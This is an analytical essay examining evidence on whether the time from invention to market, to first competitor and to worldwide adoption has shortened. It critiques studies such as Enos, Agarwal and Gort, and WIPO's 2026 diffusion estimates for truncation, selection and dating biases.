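Twenty cases are too few to fill the table. Dividing them by market and period gives six combinations with about three cases each, and dividing them further by source of funds gives 12 combinations with an average of fewer than two. If the lags vary as much as those in Enos's list, detecting a ten-year difference between two combinations would take about 22 cases in each. The simpler table would therefore need more than 130 innovations, and the fuller one more than 260.

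### The same check on other lists

Enos warned that pooling cases from different industries and dates "may produce bias". In his list, mechanical innovations seemed to take the least time, chemical and pharmaceutical ones somewhat longer, and electronic ones the longest. But his mechanical cases include five eighteenth-century spinning machines and steam engines, all of which took 11 years or less, so his ranking by type is partly a comparison of periods.

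The mix of technologies in his list did change. Only one of the 12 inventions from 1852–1912, hardened fats, was a chemical or new material, compared with 8 of the 18 from 1918–45, including nylon, DDT and streptomycin. Excluding chemicals and new materials, the average lag still fell from 26 years to 10, as much as in the full list.

A common way to remove a composition effect is to recalculate the averages with the same mix of technologies in both periods. If chemicals and materials make up one twelfth of both groups, as they did in the early one, the fall is 15 years instead of 16. If they make up eight eighteenths of both, as in the later group, the fall is between 9 and 10 years. The second estimate is less reliable because it uses the lag for hardened fats to represent all early chemicals. The change in mix therefore explains some of the fall, but probably less than the closing date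 does, since using equal windows for both groups removes nearly all of it.

Enos's history of petroleum cracking avoids most of this problem because it covers only one industry. He dated 11 inventions behind nine commercial processes. The seven inventions from 1889–1919 took a mean of about 10 years to reach a commercial refinery, and the four from 1927–37 took about 11. The median was 11 years in both groups. Grouping the inventions by introduction date produces the same two groups, because the earlier seven all came into use by 1922 and the other four between 1936 and 1950.

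These figures show no acceleration in an industry that was moving its research into company laboratories at the time. But the sample is small, and Enos chose the processes because they were very successful. The later processes used catalysts and may have been harder to engineer, so even within one industry the processes aren't perfectly comparable.

The mix of industries may also explain the small dip in the average lag in Gellman's figures for American manufacturing. Industries that spent heavily on research, which had the shortest lags, supplied 52 percent of the innovations introduced in 1953–56, 78 percent in 1965–68 and 66 percent in 1969–73. The average lag fell and then rose part of the way back over roughly the same years.

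### Counting smaller steps

The size of advance that counts as an innovation can also change within a list. Small improvements often reach the market quickly because the factory, the customers and most of the technology already exist. Suppose major innovations take 20 years and minor ones take 5. If minor ones rise from 20 to 60 percent of a list, the average falls from 17 years to 11.

Two of the cracking processes show how much this can matter. Enos traced the Burton process, which came into use in 1913, to two inventions. Two English chemists patented cracking under pressure in 1889, and around 1910 William Burton and his assistant specified the use of a narrower part of the crude oil. The lag is 24 years from the basic idea but only 3 from the improvement. For the Dubbs process of 1922, the lag is 13 years from the idea of continuous cracking and 3 from a later improvement in how the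 oil circulated. But small steps aren't always quick. Engineers thought of using gas to lift catalyst pellets in 1937, and the first commercial unit to do so opened in 1950.

Recent innovations are especially vulnerable to this bias because nobody yet knows which will turn out to be important. An author who wants as many cases from the 1950s as from the 1900s may have to include less important ones. Even Gellman's American sample, which an expert panel chose for importance, contained a smaller share of radical breakthroughs in its later years.

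The choice of cases affects the result even within one field. Klein cites a count of 20 major chemical innovations of the twentieth century, fewer than half of which took less than ten years from conception to introduction. In Enos's list, six of the nine chemicals and materials took less than ten years. Both drew on case histories collected by the economist John Jewkes and his colleagues. Using Klein's 20 cases for an early period and Enos's nine for a later one would show an acceleration that came only from the selection.

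### Wartime programmes

Wars can shorten lags for a few years. A government that needs a weapon or a drug urgently can pay for several approaches at once, build factories before the tests are finished and guarantee to buy the product. A private company would usually wait to see which approach worked.

Klein contrasts the wartime atomic weapons program, which pursued several approaches on a massive scale, with later civilian nuclear power. Nuclear power took more than 20 years to go from invention to commercialization. Both used much of the same science, but a power station also had to produce electricity at a price customers would pay, so the short lag for the weapon was a poor guide to the lag for the civilian product.

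The later part of Enos's list depends heavily on the war years. Of the list's nine inventions from 1934–45, six were in use or on sale by the end of 1944, after an average of 6 years. They include DDT, streptomycin, a jet engine and a titanium-making process introduced by the US Bureau of Mines. The other three, xerography, the polyester fibre Terylene and the long-playing record, arrived after the war and averaged 9 years. But the first six also include the ball-point pen, introduced by an Argentine firm, so not all of them were war projects. With so few cases, the difference is too small to show that the war sped up development in general.

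War can also lengthen lags by taking engineers and materials away from civilian work. Terylene, invented in 1941, didn't reach the market until 1953, perhaps partly because of the war. If wartime spending caused a fall in the average lag, lags should rise again once the spending stops. Checking that requires several groups of inventions that companies both made and developed in peacetime. Lynn's last group ends in 1950, too close to the war for this test.

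### Reasons for a real shortening

Lags could have fallen despite these biases, and there are good reasons to think that some did. The Commission attributed rapid technical progress to larger research budgets, more education, the growth of cities and better communications, all of which could shorten lags. More education gives more people the technical training to recognise a useful invention, and better communications help them hear of it sooner. The Commission didn't test whether any of these factors had shortened the lags in Lynn's table.

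The rise of company research laboratories is the best-documented possible cause. Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing Modern Invention*, digitised records of about 1.6 million US patents and linked them to census records and surveys of industrial laboratories. They found that in the early 1920s, teams and trained engineers began to rapidly replace the craftsmen who had dominated invention in the nineteenth century. Firms and their laboratories accounted for almost all the growth in teamwork between 1920 and 1945.

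For much of the nineteenth century, companies saw little point in employing inventors. In 1885 the head of American Bell's patent department wrote that it would never pay to keep "an establishment of professional inventors". Many independent inventors sold their patents, and companies spent heavily on finding useful ones. Hartog and colleagues describe several changes that made company laboratories more attractive. As companies grew, they could apply each improvement to more output, which made it more valuable. The share of Americans finishing secondary school rose from 6 percent in 1900 to 30 percent in 1930. The First World War also cut off German chemicals and dyes, which showed American companies how much they relied on German laboratories.

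Unlike a crash programme, the First World War encouraged laboratories that went on working in peacetime. If these laboratories shortened lags, the change could have lasted for decades.

A manufacturer's laboratory could shorten the incubation period in particular, because its inventors don't have to look for a manufacturer. Enos noticed that the lag seemed shorter when inventors tried to commercialise their own ideas than when they only published the general concept. The timing also fits Lynn's figures, in which average incubation nearly halved between his first two periods.

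This evidence is still indirect, because Hartog and colleagues studied who made inventions and what the patents covered, not how long the inventions took to reach the market. They also found that inventors had longer learning curves, which could slow invention even if development became faster. However, patents that combined technologies in radically new ways began to increase rapidly in the 1920s, and laboratories produced a disproportionate share of them. That counts against the idea that later inventions were mostly small, quick improvements, at least up to 1945.

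A change in the mix can be a real change in the economy. If companies began to introduce more consumer products and fewer industrial ones, the average new product did reach the market sooner, even if neither kind had become faster. The plain average then correctly measures how long new products took in each period, but only if the list reflects what the whole economy was introducing. A list of 20 major innovations is unlikely to do that.

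Whether companies became better at bringing a given kind of invention to market is a separate question, which requires comparing similar inventions across periods. This comparison is more useful for forecasting a particular technology. Adding quick consumer products to the mix can shorten the average time to market, but a company developing a new drug still has to complete trials and wait for approval.

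## The time until the first competitor arrives

Among the 46 American products that Agarwal and Gort studied, the average time between a product's introduction and the arrival of its first competitor fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced in 1967–86.

The entry lag, the time until the first competitor arrives, measures imitation and can be much shorter than the innovation lag. According to Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), people conceived of the personal computer in the 1950s and it became technically possible in the 1960s, but the first commercial machines, the Mark-8 and the MCM-70, didn't appear until 1974. The better-known Altair 8800 followed a year later. The personal computer therefore had an innovation lag of around a decade and an entry lag of a year at most.

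### Dating the first sale and the first rival

Poletti, Engelland and Ling, in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, explain that Agarwal and Gort took their dates from the *Thomas Register*, an annual directory of American manufacturers. The directory dates events only to the nearest year, and this imprecision matters much more for a lag of 3 years than for one of 33.

The interval probably ends when the number of producers takes off, not when the second firm arrives. Michael Gort and the economist Steven Klepper had already divided the life of a product market into five stages. Gort and Konakayama (1978), in *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation*, describe the first stage as the period when the original producers have no competitors, and the second as starting at the take-off. But Jovanovic and Tse (2009), in *Entry and Exit Echoes*, note that the first stage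 usually had two or three producers. If Agarwal and Gort measured to the take-off, some of their pioneers had a rival for years before "entry" began.

The start date can be just as uncertain. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, used the same directory for 33 products and dated photocopying machines to 1940. Haloid sold its first xerographic copier nine years later, so the directory's heading must include older copying methods. That definition of the market makes Haloid a late follower, but Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object to that label and class the company as the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Agarwal's list also dates paints to 1934, although paint was already on sale before then.

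Television shows most clearly how the lag depends on the chosen introduction date. Gort and Klepper dated its introduction to 1929, but Jovanovic and Tse prefer a source that puts it in 1947, partly because the government banned sales during the war. Gort and Konakayama begin their own study of entry into television in 1946, so the pioneers' head start could have lasted as long as 17 years or hardly existed. Hindsight dating can therefore stretch the early entry lags more than the late ones, as it does with innovation lags.

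### How fast the lag fell

Poletti and colleagues report that Agarwal and Gort's trend line has a slope of −0.0293 a year. This very probably means that the lag shrank by about 2.9 percent a year. At that rate, a lag of 33 years in 1900 would fall to 3.5 years by 1977, the middle of the last period, almost exactly the average Agarwal and Gort found for that period. If the lag had instead shrunk by 0.0293 years every year, it would have fallen by only about two years over the same time.

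The last average on the line is based on only five products, according to Poletti and colleagues. They date those products to 1980–84, while Agarwal and Gort date them to 1967–86. The first average probably also comes from few products, because only six of the 33 in Agarwal's 1998 list date from before 1930, while 19 date from the 1930s and 1940s.

If the first group also had about six products, and their lags varied as much as an exponential distribution implies, the standard error of the 33-year average would be about 13 years. The fall of nearly 30 years is a little over twice that, so it's unlikely to be due to chance, but the true average for the early products could easily have been 20 or 45 years.

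### The earlier study by Gort and Klepper

Gort and Klepper's 1982 paper, *Time Paths in the Diffusion of Product Innovations*, also covered 46 products, but these can't be the same 46, because the later study includes products from the 1980s and Agarwal says the earlier data ended in 1973.

The two samples probably overlap heavily. Of the 33 products Agarwal studied in 1998, 31 came from the Gort–Klepper pool, and she added contact lenses and video cassette recorders. She dropped 15 of the original products for practical reasons, such as directory listings that were missing in some years or had changed definition (nylon and computers) and the end of manufacturing (DDT). She collected the data again herself, which guards against copying errors, but two studies of largely the same products are not independent evidence of a general trend.

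For some of the Gort–Klepper products, Jovanovic and Tse give two figures that together set limits on the length of the first stage. The first figure, the number of years from the first sale until the number of producers began to fall, is the maximum. The second is the number of years from the take-off to the midpoint of the fall, and subtracting it from the first gives the minimum. For nylon and the ball-point pen, the number of producers hadn't begun to fall by 1973, so both figures run to the end of the data and the difference is the exact length of the first stage.

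| Product | First sold | Length of first stage (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 1898 or earlier | 27 to 36 |
| Zippers | 1910 or earlier | 25 to 63 |
| Styrene | 1930s | 19 to 31 |
| Electric shavers | 1930s | 2 to 8 |
| Fluorescent lamps | 1930s | 2 at most |
| Nylon | 1930s | about 13 |
| DDT | 1940s | 12 at most |
| Penicillin | 1940s | 7 at most |
| Ball-point pens | 1940s | about 10 |

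The take-off came after at least 25 years for both of the oldest products and within 13 years for six of the seven later ones. The date for phonograph records follows from Jovanovic and Tse's remark that the number of producers was already shrinking in 1934, at least 36 years after the first sale. Agarwal dates the product to 1908, which would shorten its first stage by at least ten years.

### Testing for the closing date

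Agarwal and Gort grouped products by when they went on sale and measured how long rivals took to arrive. Some of the fall could therefore come from right truncation, which leaves out products whose first rival arrived after the data ended. Agarwal's 1998 data ran to 1991. If the joint study used the same records, a product from 1977 had 14 years to attract competitors, while one from 1900 had 91.

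The closing date need not distort the result if the researchers kept products that had no competitors by then and treated their time to first competitor as incomplete. But the sample may never have included any such products. Nearly all the products in the 1998 list went on to have several producers, which suggests that the researchers chose products with a full history of competition.

The table assumes the worst case, in which the study left out every product that still had no competitors. The third column shows the averages the truncation formula would give if the true mean had stayed at 33 years. The last column follows Agarwal and Gort's trend line, starting at 33 years in 1900.

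| Year of introduction | Years observed, to 1991 | Mean lag if nothing had changed | Mean lag on the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 91 | 27 | 33 |
| 1920 | 71 | 24 | 18 |
| 1940 | 51 | 19 | 10 |
| 1960 | 31 | 13 | 6 |
| 1977 | 14 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Truncation alone would have made the average fall by about three quarters, while Agarwal and Gort found a fall of nine tenths. With a true mean of 33 years, products observed for 20 years would show an average of about 9 years, and products observed for 10 years an average of 4.8. The last group is weak evidence of a real decline because it contains only five products. If Poletti and colleagues are right that these products date from 1980–84, truncation would give an average of 4.3 years, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and the reported 3.4.

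The products from around 1940 are much better evidence, because there were many of them and they had half a century to attract competitors. Their average on the trend line is about half of what truncation would produce. But a line fitted to the whole century is a poor substitute for the group's own average, because the extremes at either end affect its slope.

The Gort–Klepper products give some direct support. Those from the 1930s and 1940s had roughly 30 years to attract competitors before the data ended. If the true mean had still been 33 years, just over half of the products that attracted competitors in that time would have done so within 13 years, and the chance of at least six out of seven doing so would have been about one in ten. This suggests that the mean had fallen, but these seven products are in the table only because enough other data on them survived.

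Research from 1981 by Edwin Mansfield, cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, provides better evidence. He found that rivals had successfully duplicated 60 percent of patented innovations within four years of their introduction. Measuring the share copied within a fixed time avoids the truncation problem, as long as every innovation was at least four years old. Under the exponential assumption, a share of 60 percent implies a mean lag of about 4.4 years, not far from Agarwal and Gort's 3.4, while a mean lag of 33 years would give a share of only 11 percent.

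Mansfield measured duplication, and a firm can duplicate a product without establishing itself in the market. The innovations he studied were also probably less important, on average, than jet engines and antibiotics. Even so, his result is hard to reconcile with an entry lag that was still around 33 years, so most of the fall in the lag is probably real.

### A change in the products

The mix of products could account for part of the change. The six earliest products in Agarwal's list are phonograph records, combination locks, outboard motors, gyroscopes, electric blankets and polariscopes (instruments that reveal stress in glass). The seven from the 1950s include guided missiles, radar antenna assemblies, nuclear reactors and rocket engines. Agarwal classes three of the six earliest products as technical, compared with six of the seven from the 1950s.

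The later lags might be short partly because the state was a customer. A government buying missiles may want a second supplier and can pay one to set up production, which buyers of electric blankets don't do. But government buying is unlikely to be the full explanation, since electric shavers and fluorescent lamps, consumer products from the 1930s and 1940s, also attracted rivals within a few years.

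### Studies of later products

*An Empirical Analysis of Follower Entry Timing Decisions* (Vakratsas, Rao and Kalyanaram, 2003) also found that followers entered sooner in newer product categories. Poletti and colleagues say that all 95 products in the study came out before 1984, though it is sometimes cited as a sign that the trend continued.

Poletti and colleagues covered the next two decades themselves. Three researchers went through every new-product announcement in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1985 to 2004 and kept the 630 products that all three considered new to the world. They then searched newspapers, databases and trade journals for the first imitation of each, and found one for 423 of them. The average time between the announcement of a product and that of its first imitation fell from 1.03 years in 1985 to 0.47 years in 2004.

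The change of study explains the sudden drop in the lag from 3.4 years in the earlier series to about 1 year in this one. Poletti and colleagues measured the time until the first imitator's announcement, while Agarwal and Gort probably measured the time until entry took off. The products were different too. About half of the 423 products were food, drink, tobacco, soap or cosmetics, and the researchers left out cars and pharmaceuticals because advance publicity made their announcement dates unclear.

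Poletti and colleagues' comparison of trends also needs correcting. They report that the lag fell by 0.031 a year and conclude that the rate of decline hadn't changed from Agarwal and Gort's 0.0293. But their figure is in years, and the earlier one is very probably a proportion. As a proportion, their average lag fell by about 4 percent a year, somewhat faster than the earlier 2.9 percent. The difference matters for extrapolation, because a lag that fell by 0.031 years every year would have reached zero around 2019, while a lag that falls by 4 percent a year never reaches zero.

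The date the search for imitators ended can't explain much of this decline. The longest lead in the data is 625 days, so even a search that ended in December 2004 could have missed only imitators of products announced after April 2003. The trend line had already fallen to between 0.6 and 0.7 years by 2002.

The 625-day maximum is odd, because products from 1985 had nearly 20 years to attract an imitator. If the 423 leads were exponentially distributed with an average of 0.88 years, about 60 of them should have been longer than 625 days. Perhaps products like these attract imitators quickly or not at all. The search may also have missed most slow imitators, in which case some of the 207 products counted as never imitated did eventually have rivals.

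The averages leave out those 207 products, so survivorship bias could explain some of the decline if slow imitators increasingly stayed out of the market. The share of each year's products that attracted a rival within two years would help settle this, but the study gives only the overall share, 67 percent.

Poletti and colleagues tested whether the mix of industries changed by splitting the period into thirds and comparing the industries in each third with those in the whole sample. They found no significant change. Their test statistics ranged from 5.6 to 11.1, well below the usual threshold of about 35 for 24 industries. They used a threshold of 13, so their conclusion is safer than they suggest. But with about 140 products in each third, the test would miss a moderate shift towards products that are easy to copy.

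### Why rivals came sooner

Before looking at their data, Agarwal and Gort considered good reasons why the entry lag might lengthen or shorten. Lieberman and Montgomery list several things that protect a pioneer, including patents, control of scarce materials or locations, and customers' switching costs. A pioneer also learns by producing. Gort and Konakayama studied six products, including transistors and television sets, after entry had taken off and found that existing firms' accumulated experience and goodwill discouraged newcomers. If products became harder to make over the century, this advantage should have grown and lengthened the lag.

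Agarwal and Gort concluded that competitors came to arrive sooner, mainly because pioneers lost much of their absolute cost advantage. A firm with this advantage can make a product more cheaply than a newcomer at any scale of production, usually because it knows something the newcomer doesn't. As knowledge and skilled workers began to move more easily between firms, newcomers could catch up sooner. Larger markets also helped by leaving room for more producers.

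Mansfield's research fits this account. Lieberman and Montgomery report that, in his studies, imitators spent about 65 percent as much as the pioneer, and detailed knowledge of a new product tended to leak out within a year of its introduction. It leaked through publications, conversations with customers, employees who changed jobs, and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works). These figures show that copying was fairly cheap and quick by the 1980s, but not that it had been slower in 1900. The evidence for this explanation is therefore weaker than the evidence that the time to the first competitor fell.

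Rivals may also have become more eager to enter quickly. Vakratsas and colleagues start from the finding that followers lose market share by delaying. But waiting lets a firm see whether customers want the product and avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Dacko, Stoneman and Kastrinaki (2015), in *New Product Introduction*, studied 99 firms that followed pioneers into low-fat foods in the United States in the 1990s. Some launched within months, and others took more than six years. Low-fat foods aren't especially hard to copy, so much of that difference must come from when firms noticed the opportunity and whether they thought it worth pursuing.

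### What the entry lag implies about the innovation lag

Easier transfer of knowledge could shorten both the innovation lag and the entry lag. An inventor who can hire an experienced engineer, or read how others solved a materials problem, may get a product to market sooner, and a rival can hire the same engineer or read the same article to copy it. If this was the main cause of the fall in the entry lag, the innovation lag probably fell somewhat too.

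Other causes could shorten the entry lag without shortening development. Weaker patents let rivals enter earlier, but they could delay the pioneer's development, because a company that expects quick imitation has less reason to pay for a long project. A larger number of capable rivals would also shorten the pioneer's head start, however long development took.

When an invention is slow to reach the market, competitors can enter sooner after its launch, because they have had more time to learn the underlying science and start their own projects. Some very short entry lags may therefore reflect parallel development more than imitation. Poletti and colleagues found that a third firm announced its product an average of 115 days after the second, and this gap barely changed over the two decades. Few firms could design, test and manufacture a new product in 115 days, so many of the third firms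 had probably started work before the second announced anything.

Some products appear both in Enos's list of innovation lags and among the Gort–Klepper products, so the two lags can be compared for the same product. Nylon took 11 years to reach the market and about 13 more to attract a wave of competitors. The zipper took 27 years to reach the market and at least 25 more to attract competitors, while DDT took 3 years and then at most 12. The fluorescent lamp took 79 years to reach the market, but competitors arrived within two years of its introduction.

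## The time until wide use

The newest large claim of acceleration, in the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, is about how quickly technologies spread around the world. For that report, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates adoption lags for 31 technologies in 139 countries. It reports that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000.

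The report's opening chapter, WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, measures each adoption lag from a technology's invention to its first recorded adoption in a particular country. It concludes that "the time between invention and first use has drastically shortened". The average covers the first use in every country, so it combines the innovation lag, which is the time an invention took to reach the market, with the time it took to spread to other countries.

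### Estimating when a technology arrived

Few countries recorded when somebody first used a telephone or a tractor, so Fink and colleagues infer the year from how use grew afterwards, using a method that the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn developed in 2010. Comin and Hobijn noticed that a technology's growth curve has much the same shape in every country. On a graph of the logarithm of telephone lines relative to national income, for example, each country's curve looks like the others shifted sideways, up or down. A shift to the right means that the telephone arrived later, and a shift down means that the country used it less.

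In simplified form, the curve is

log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the country's adoption lag. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b adds steady growth. The last term adds growth of c / (t − τ − D) a year, which is fast just after the technology arrives and then fades. Ten years after arrival, it is a tenth of what it was after one year. The estimate of D is the value that best matches how growth slowed down.

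The method can date an arrival that nobody recorded, but it often fails. Fink and colleagues discarded 958 of their 2,233 combinations of country and technology because the estimate was too imprecise or put the arrival more than ten years before the invention. They kept estimates that put the arrival up to ten years before the invention, so the first percentile of the estimated lags is below zero for 17 of the 31 technologies.

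### Earlier arrival, but not deeper use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) used this method on 25 technologies from the last two centuries. The average adoption lag was 42 years, and the lag at the 90th percentile was ten times the lag at the 10th. Lags fell everywhere, but most in the countries that had been slowest to adopt, so the gap between when technologies reached rich and poor countries gradually narrowed.

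Once a technology had arrived, non-Western countries used it on average 47 percent as intensively as Western ones, and the gap was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the trends in arrival times and intensity of use together explain 75 percent of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. A 2013 version of their paper put the share at 80 percent.

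Fink and colleagues extended the data with electric cars, solar and wind power, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Their overall averages are close to the earlier ones, with a lag of 41 years and an intensity of 53 percent in developing economies, but they revise the trend in use. For 4G, they estimate that developing economies reach 135 percent of the intensity of advanced ones.

That figure calls for caution because the mobile data count everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The method also adjusts for income. Nearly everyone in a rich country may be within reach of 4G, and coverage can't exceed 100%, so a poor country with the same coverage will seem to use the technology more intensively than its income would predict.

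### How steep is the fall?

The abstract's figure of 15 years doesn't match the paper's table. Only 3G and 4G were invented after 2000, and their average lags are 7 and 2 years. Weighting each technology by its number of countries gives an average of 55 years for inventions before 1950, 17 years for those since 1950, and 5 years for those since 2000. The abstract's figures of 50 and 15 years are probably for technologies invented before and after 1950.

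Fink and colleagues also fitted trend lines to the logarithm of the lag. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag fell by 0.68 percent in the 17 advanced economies and by 1.22 percent in developing economies. The table shows the typical lags these lines imply.

| Year of invention | Advanced economies (years) | Developing economies (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 39 | 94 |
| 1900 | 23 | 35 |
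| 1980 | 13 | 13 |
| 2009 | 11 | 9 |

The lines cross in about 1980, and after that they imply that poorer countries get new technologies first. This suggests that a constant percentage fall is too simple a description and shouldn't be used to forecast.

For inventions since 1990, Fink and colleagues report a fall of 5.7 percent a year, compared with 0.9 percent for earlier ones. The difference depends on only three technologies, all successive generations of mobile network, so the regression's 90 observations share three invention dates. Fink and colleagues had to discard 153 of their 251 country estimates for these networks, and they advise caution about the result for advanced economies, which uses 12 observations. The 2G data start in 2000, but the average estimated arrival was in 1999, so most 2G arrival dates are extrapolated backwards from later growth.

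### A start date that moves towards the first sale

The dating rule also changes partway through the list. Fink and colleagues date mobile phones and electric cars from 1973 and solar power from Bell Laboratories' 1954 silicon cell, well before these products were on general sale. But they date 2G from its 1991 launch in Finland, 3G from its 2001 public launch in Japan, and 4G from its 2009 commercial introduction in Norway. The lags for the three newest technologies therefore leave out the years of development.

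Wind power has the same problem. Fink and colleagues count from 1978, when a large turbine opened at Tvind in Denmark. Another chart in WIPO's report, which uses figures from the International Energy Agency, puts the prototype in 1957 and the market introduction in 1978. Counting from the prototype would raise wind's average adoption lag from 23 years to 44.

Subtracting the time before commercial introduction roughly corrects for this. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) dates the invention of the mobile phone to 1973 and the first commercial system, in Japan, to 1979. For solar power, the agency dates market introduction to 1983, while Gross and colleagues found that it took 37 years, which gives 1991.

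| Technology | Adoption lag as published (years) | Part before commercial introduction | Part after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 56 | 29 to 37 | 19 to 27 |
| Mobile phone | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Wind power | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| 2G | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3G | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 4G | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The published lag halves between the mobile phone and 3G, but the average time from commercial introduction to arrival in a country falls only from 8 years to 7. Almost all of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in start date. 4G did spread faster, although operators could add it to existing networks and sites. The averages cover different sets of countries, from 23 for 2G to 71 for the mobile phone, so small differences mean little.

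### What the closing date leaves out

The data for mobile networks end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 22 years for 3G or 14 for 4G. Fink and colleagues don't mention correcting for this limit, although WIPO left recent years out of its patent-citation chart for the same reason.

Truncation probably didn't cause most of the fall, though it could have. If the true average had stayed at 41 years and lags followed an exponential distribution, truncation would have produced averages of about 10 years for 3G and 7 for 4G. But 58 percent of countries would still have been without 3G in 2023, and 71 percent without 4G. WIPO reports that coverage by both has largely levelled off as they approach saturation, so few slow countries can be missing from the averages.

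The choice of technologies is a more serious problem. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. An invention from 2001 could meet that condition by 2023 only if it spread quickly. Solar power took an average of 56 years to reach a country, and at that pace an invention from 2001 would arrive in 2057 on average. The list therefore can't show whether slow technologies have become rarer since 2000. WIPO's summary chart also includes generative AI, which the report's opening chapter leaves out of the estimates for lack of long-run data.

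Some of the lags for older technologies may be overestimated. The formula works only if a technology arrived before the country's data begin, so the first year of data sets an upper limit on the lag. For tractors, which Fink and colleagues date from 1892, the median lag and the 99th percentile are both 69 years, so about half of the 86 countries have an estimated arrival in 1961. For fertiliser, dated from 1910, both figures are 51 years, which again gives 1961, probably because the United Nations' farm statistics start in that year. Many of these countries probably had tractors well before then. If so, their true lags were shorter, and the long-run fall in lags was smaller than it appears.

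This error also affects newer inventions. The data for electric cars start in 2010, 37 years after the invention date used, and the average lag is also 37 years.

How far lags appear to fall also depends on which technologies are counted. Differences between technologies explain 58 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explain 28 percent, when each is considered alone. Fink and colleagues date the mobile phone, the personal computer and the electric car to 1973, but the first two took an average of 14 years to arrive and the third took 37. WIPO attributes the electric car's delay to charging networks, grid capacity and late government incentives. A list that ends with three mobile networks will show a steeper fall than one that ends with electric cars, solar panels and wind turbines.

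### Sixteen energy technologies

Bento and Wilson found no such acceleration when they measured how long new energy technologies took to become established. They studied 16 technologies, from the steam engine to the compact fluorescent lamp, each in the country or region where it was first commercialised. They call the period they measured the "formative phase". It starts with the first product in a continuing series, which excludes one-off sales, and ends when the technology reaches 2.5 percent of its potential market, the share that the sociologist Everett Rogers assigned to the most adventurous buyers.

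The phase lasted 22 years on average, ranging from 4 years for catalytic cracking of oil to 85 for the stationary steam engine. These figures depend heavily on the chosen dates. When Bento and Wilson measured from the earliest of their start dates to the latest of their end dates for each technology, the average was 75 years.

Bento and Wilson saw "no clear trend" towards shorter phases, and their figures for individual technologies support this. The phases averaged 20 years for the eight technologies commercialised between 1811 and 1908, and 15 years for the seven commercialised from 1942 onwards. But those seven include catalytic cracking, jet aircraft and nuclear power, whose development they link to the Second World War. The other four (wind power, electric bicycles, mobile phones and compact fluorescent lamps) averaged 21 years.

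Bento and Wilson tested several possible reasons why some technologies took longer than others. Technologies that could easily replace an existing one, such as wind turbines connected to an electricity grid, took 17 years on average. Those that needed new infrastructure or new habits took 31. The explanation is plausible, but the gap depends almost entirely on the steam engine. The other five technologies in the slower group averaged about 20 years.

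The size of each unit, its initial cost and its working life had no detectable effect. Technologies whose units grew a lot in size had shorter phases, the opposite of what Bento and Wilson expected. They think the wartime cases may be distorting some of these comparisons. They ran ten tests and counted a difference as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in five. Five of the tests met that threshold, compared with about two expected by chance alone.

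### From invention to market in the same technologies

The formative phase starts with commercial production, so it leaves out the innovation lag. But Bento and Wilson also list invention dates, mostly from earlier lists such as Mensch's, so the lag can be calculated. The median time from invention to the first continuing series was 56 years for the 11 technologies invented before 1900 and 11 years for the five invented later. (Catalytic cracking has no date for a continuing series, so its lag is measured to the first commercial plant.) Grouping by introduction date gives a smaller fall, from 43 years for technologies introduced before 1910 to 13 years for those introduced after 1940.

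The median falls under both groupings, which is some evidence that the time really did shorten. But the invention dates for older technologies are doubtful. The lists date the steamship from 1707, a century before Robert Fulton's *Clermont*, and both coal-fired and gas-fired electricity from 1842. These dates probably mark early precursors, so some of the fall may come from how older inventions were dated in hindsight.

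Gross and colleagues used a narrower rule, usually the first laboratory test of a prototype. The table compares the two sets of dates. Its figures for nuclear and wind power come from the chart in WIPO's report, which uses the same starting years as Gross and colleagues.

| Technology | Prototype to market (years) | Invention to continuing series, Bento and Wilson (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 23 | 28 |
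| Nuclear power | 18 | 11 |
| Wind power | 21 | 89 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp | 5 | 8 |

For three of the four technologies, the two papers differ by no more than seven years. They differ by 68 years on wind power because Bento and Wilson start from an 1888 machine. By their dates, wind was one of the slowest nineteenth-century inventions to reach wide use, while Gross and colleagues' dates make it a 1950s invention that took an ordinary length of time.

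The trend is much weaker under the narrower rule. Gross and colleagues found that 13 technologies took between 5 and 37 years to go from invention to market. The oldest, the car, took 23 years, while solar power, invented seven decades later, took 37. Of the six energy technologies in WIPO's chart, the earliest is direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, which took 62 years from its 1909 prototype. The next four, from 1941 to 1979, took between 18 and 29 years with no clear trend, and LED lighting, from 1992, took 10. If LED lighting had needed 30 years, it would not yet have been on the market when WIPO published its figures in 2020.

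Gross and colleagues noticed that the more recent products in their sample generally seemed to reach wide use sooner, but said a larger sample was needed to confirm this. They also identified a bias in their method. Their threshold for wide use is a fifth of the peak number in use, and for products that are still spreading they treat the current number as the peak. If 10 million units are in use today, the product counts as widely used from the year it passed 2 million. If the number later rises to 40 million, the threshold becomes 8 million, and the date of wide use moves later.

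The time from invention to wide use again differed greatly by kind of technology, with a median of 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity and 27 for the nine consumer and end-use products. Policy can also delay a technology's spread. Efficient gas-fired power stations reached wide use in Britain within 5 years of their introduction, but only after a 15-year moratorium on generating electricity from gas had ended.

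Bento and Wilson cite two studies of other products. Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus found in 2002 that 30 American product innovations took an average of 30 years from invention to commercialisation, and another 14 years before sales took off. A 1999 study of consumer durables by Rajeev Kohli and colleagues found no evidence that the time before launch had shortened.

### How much of the fall could come from the innovation lag?

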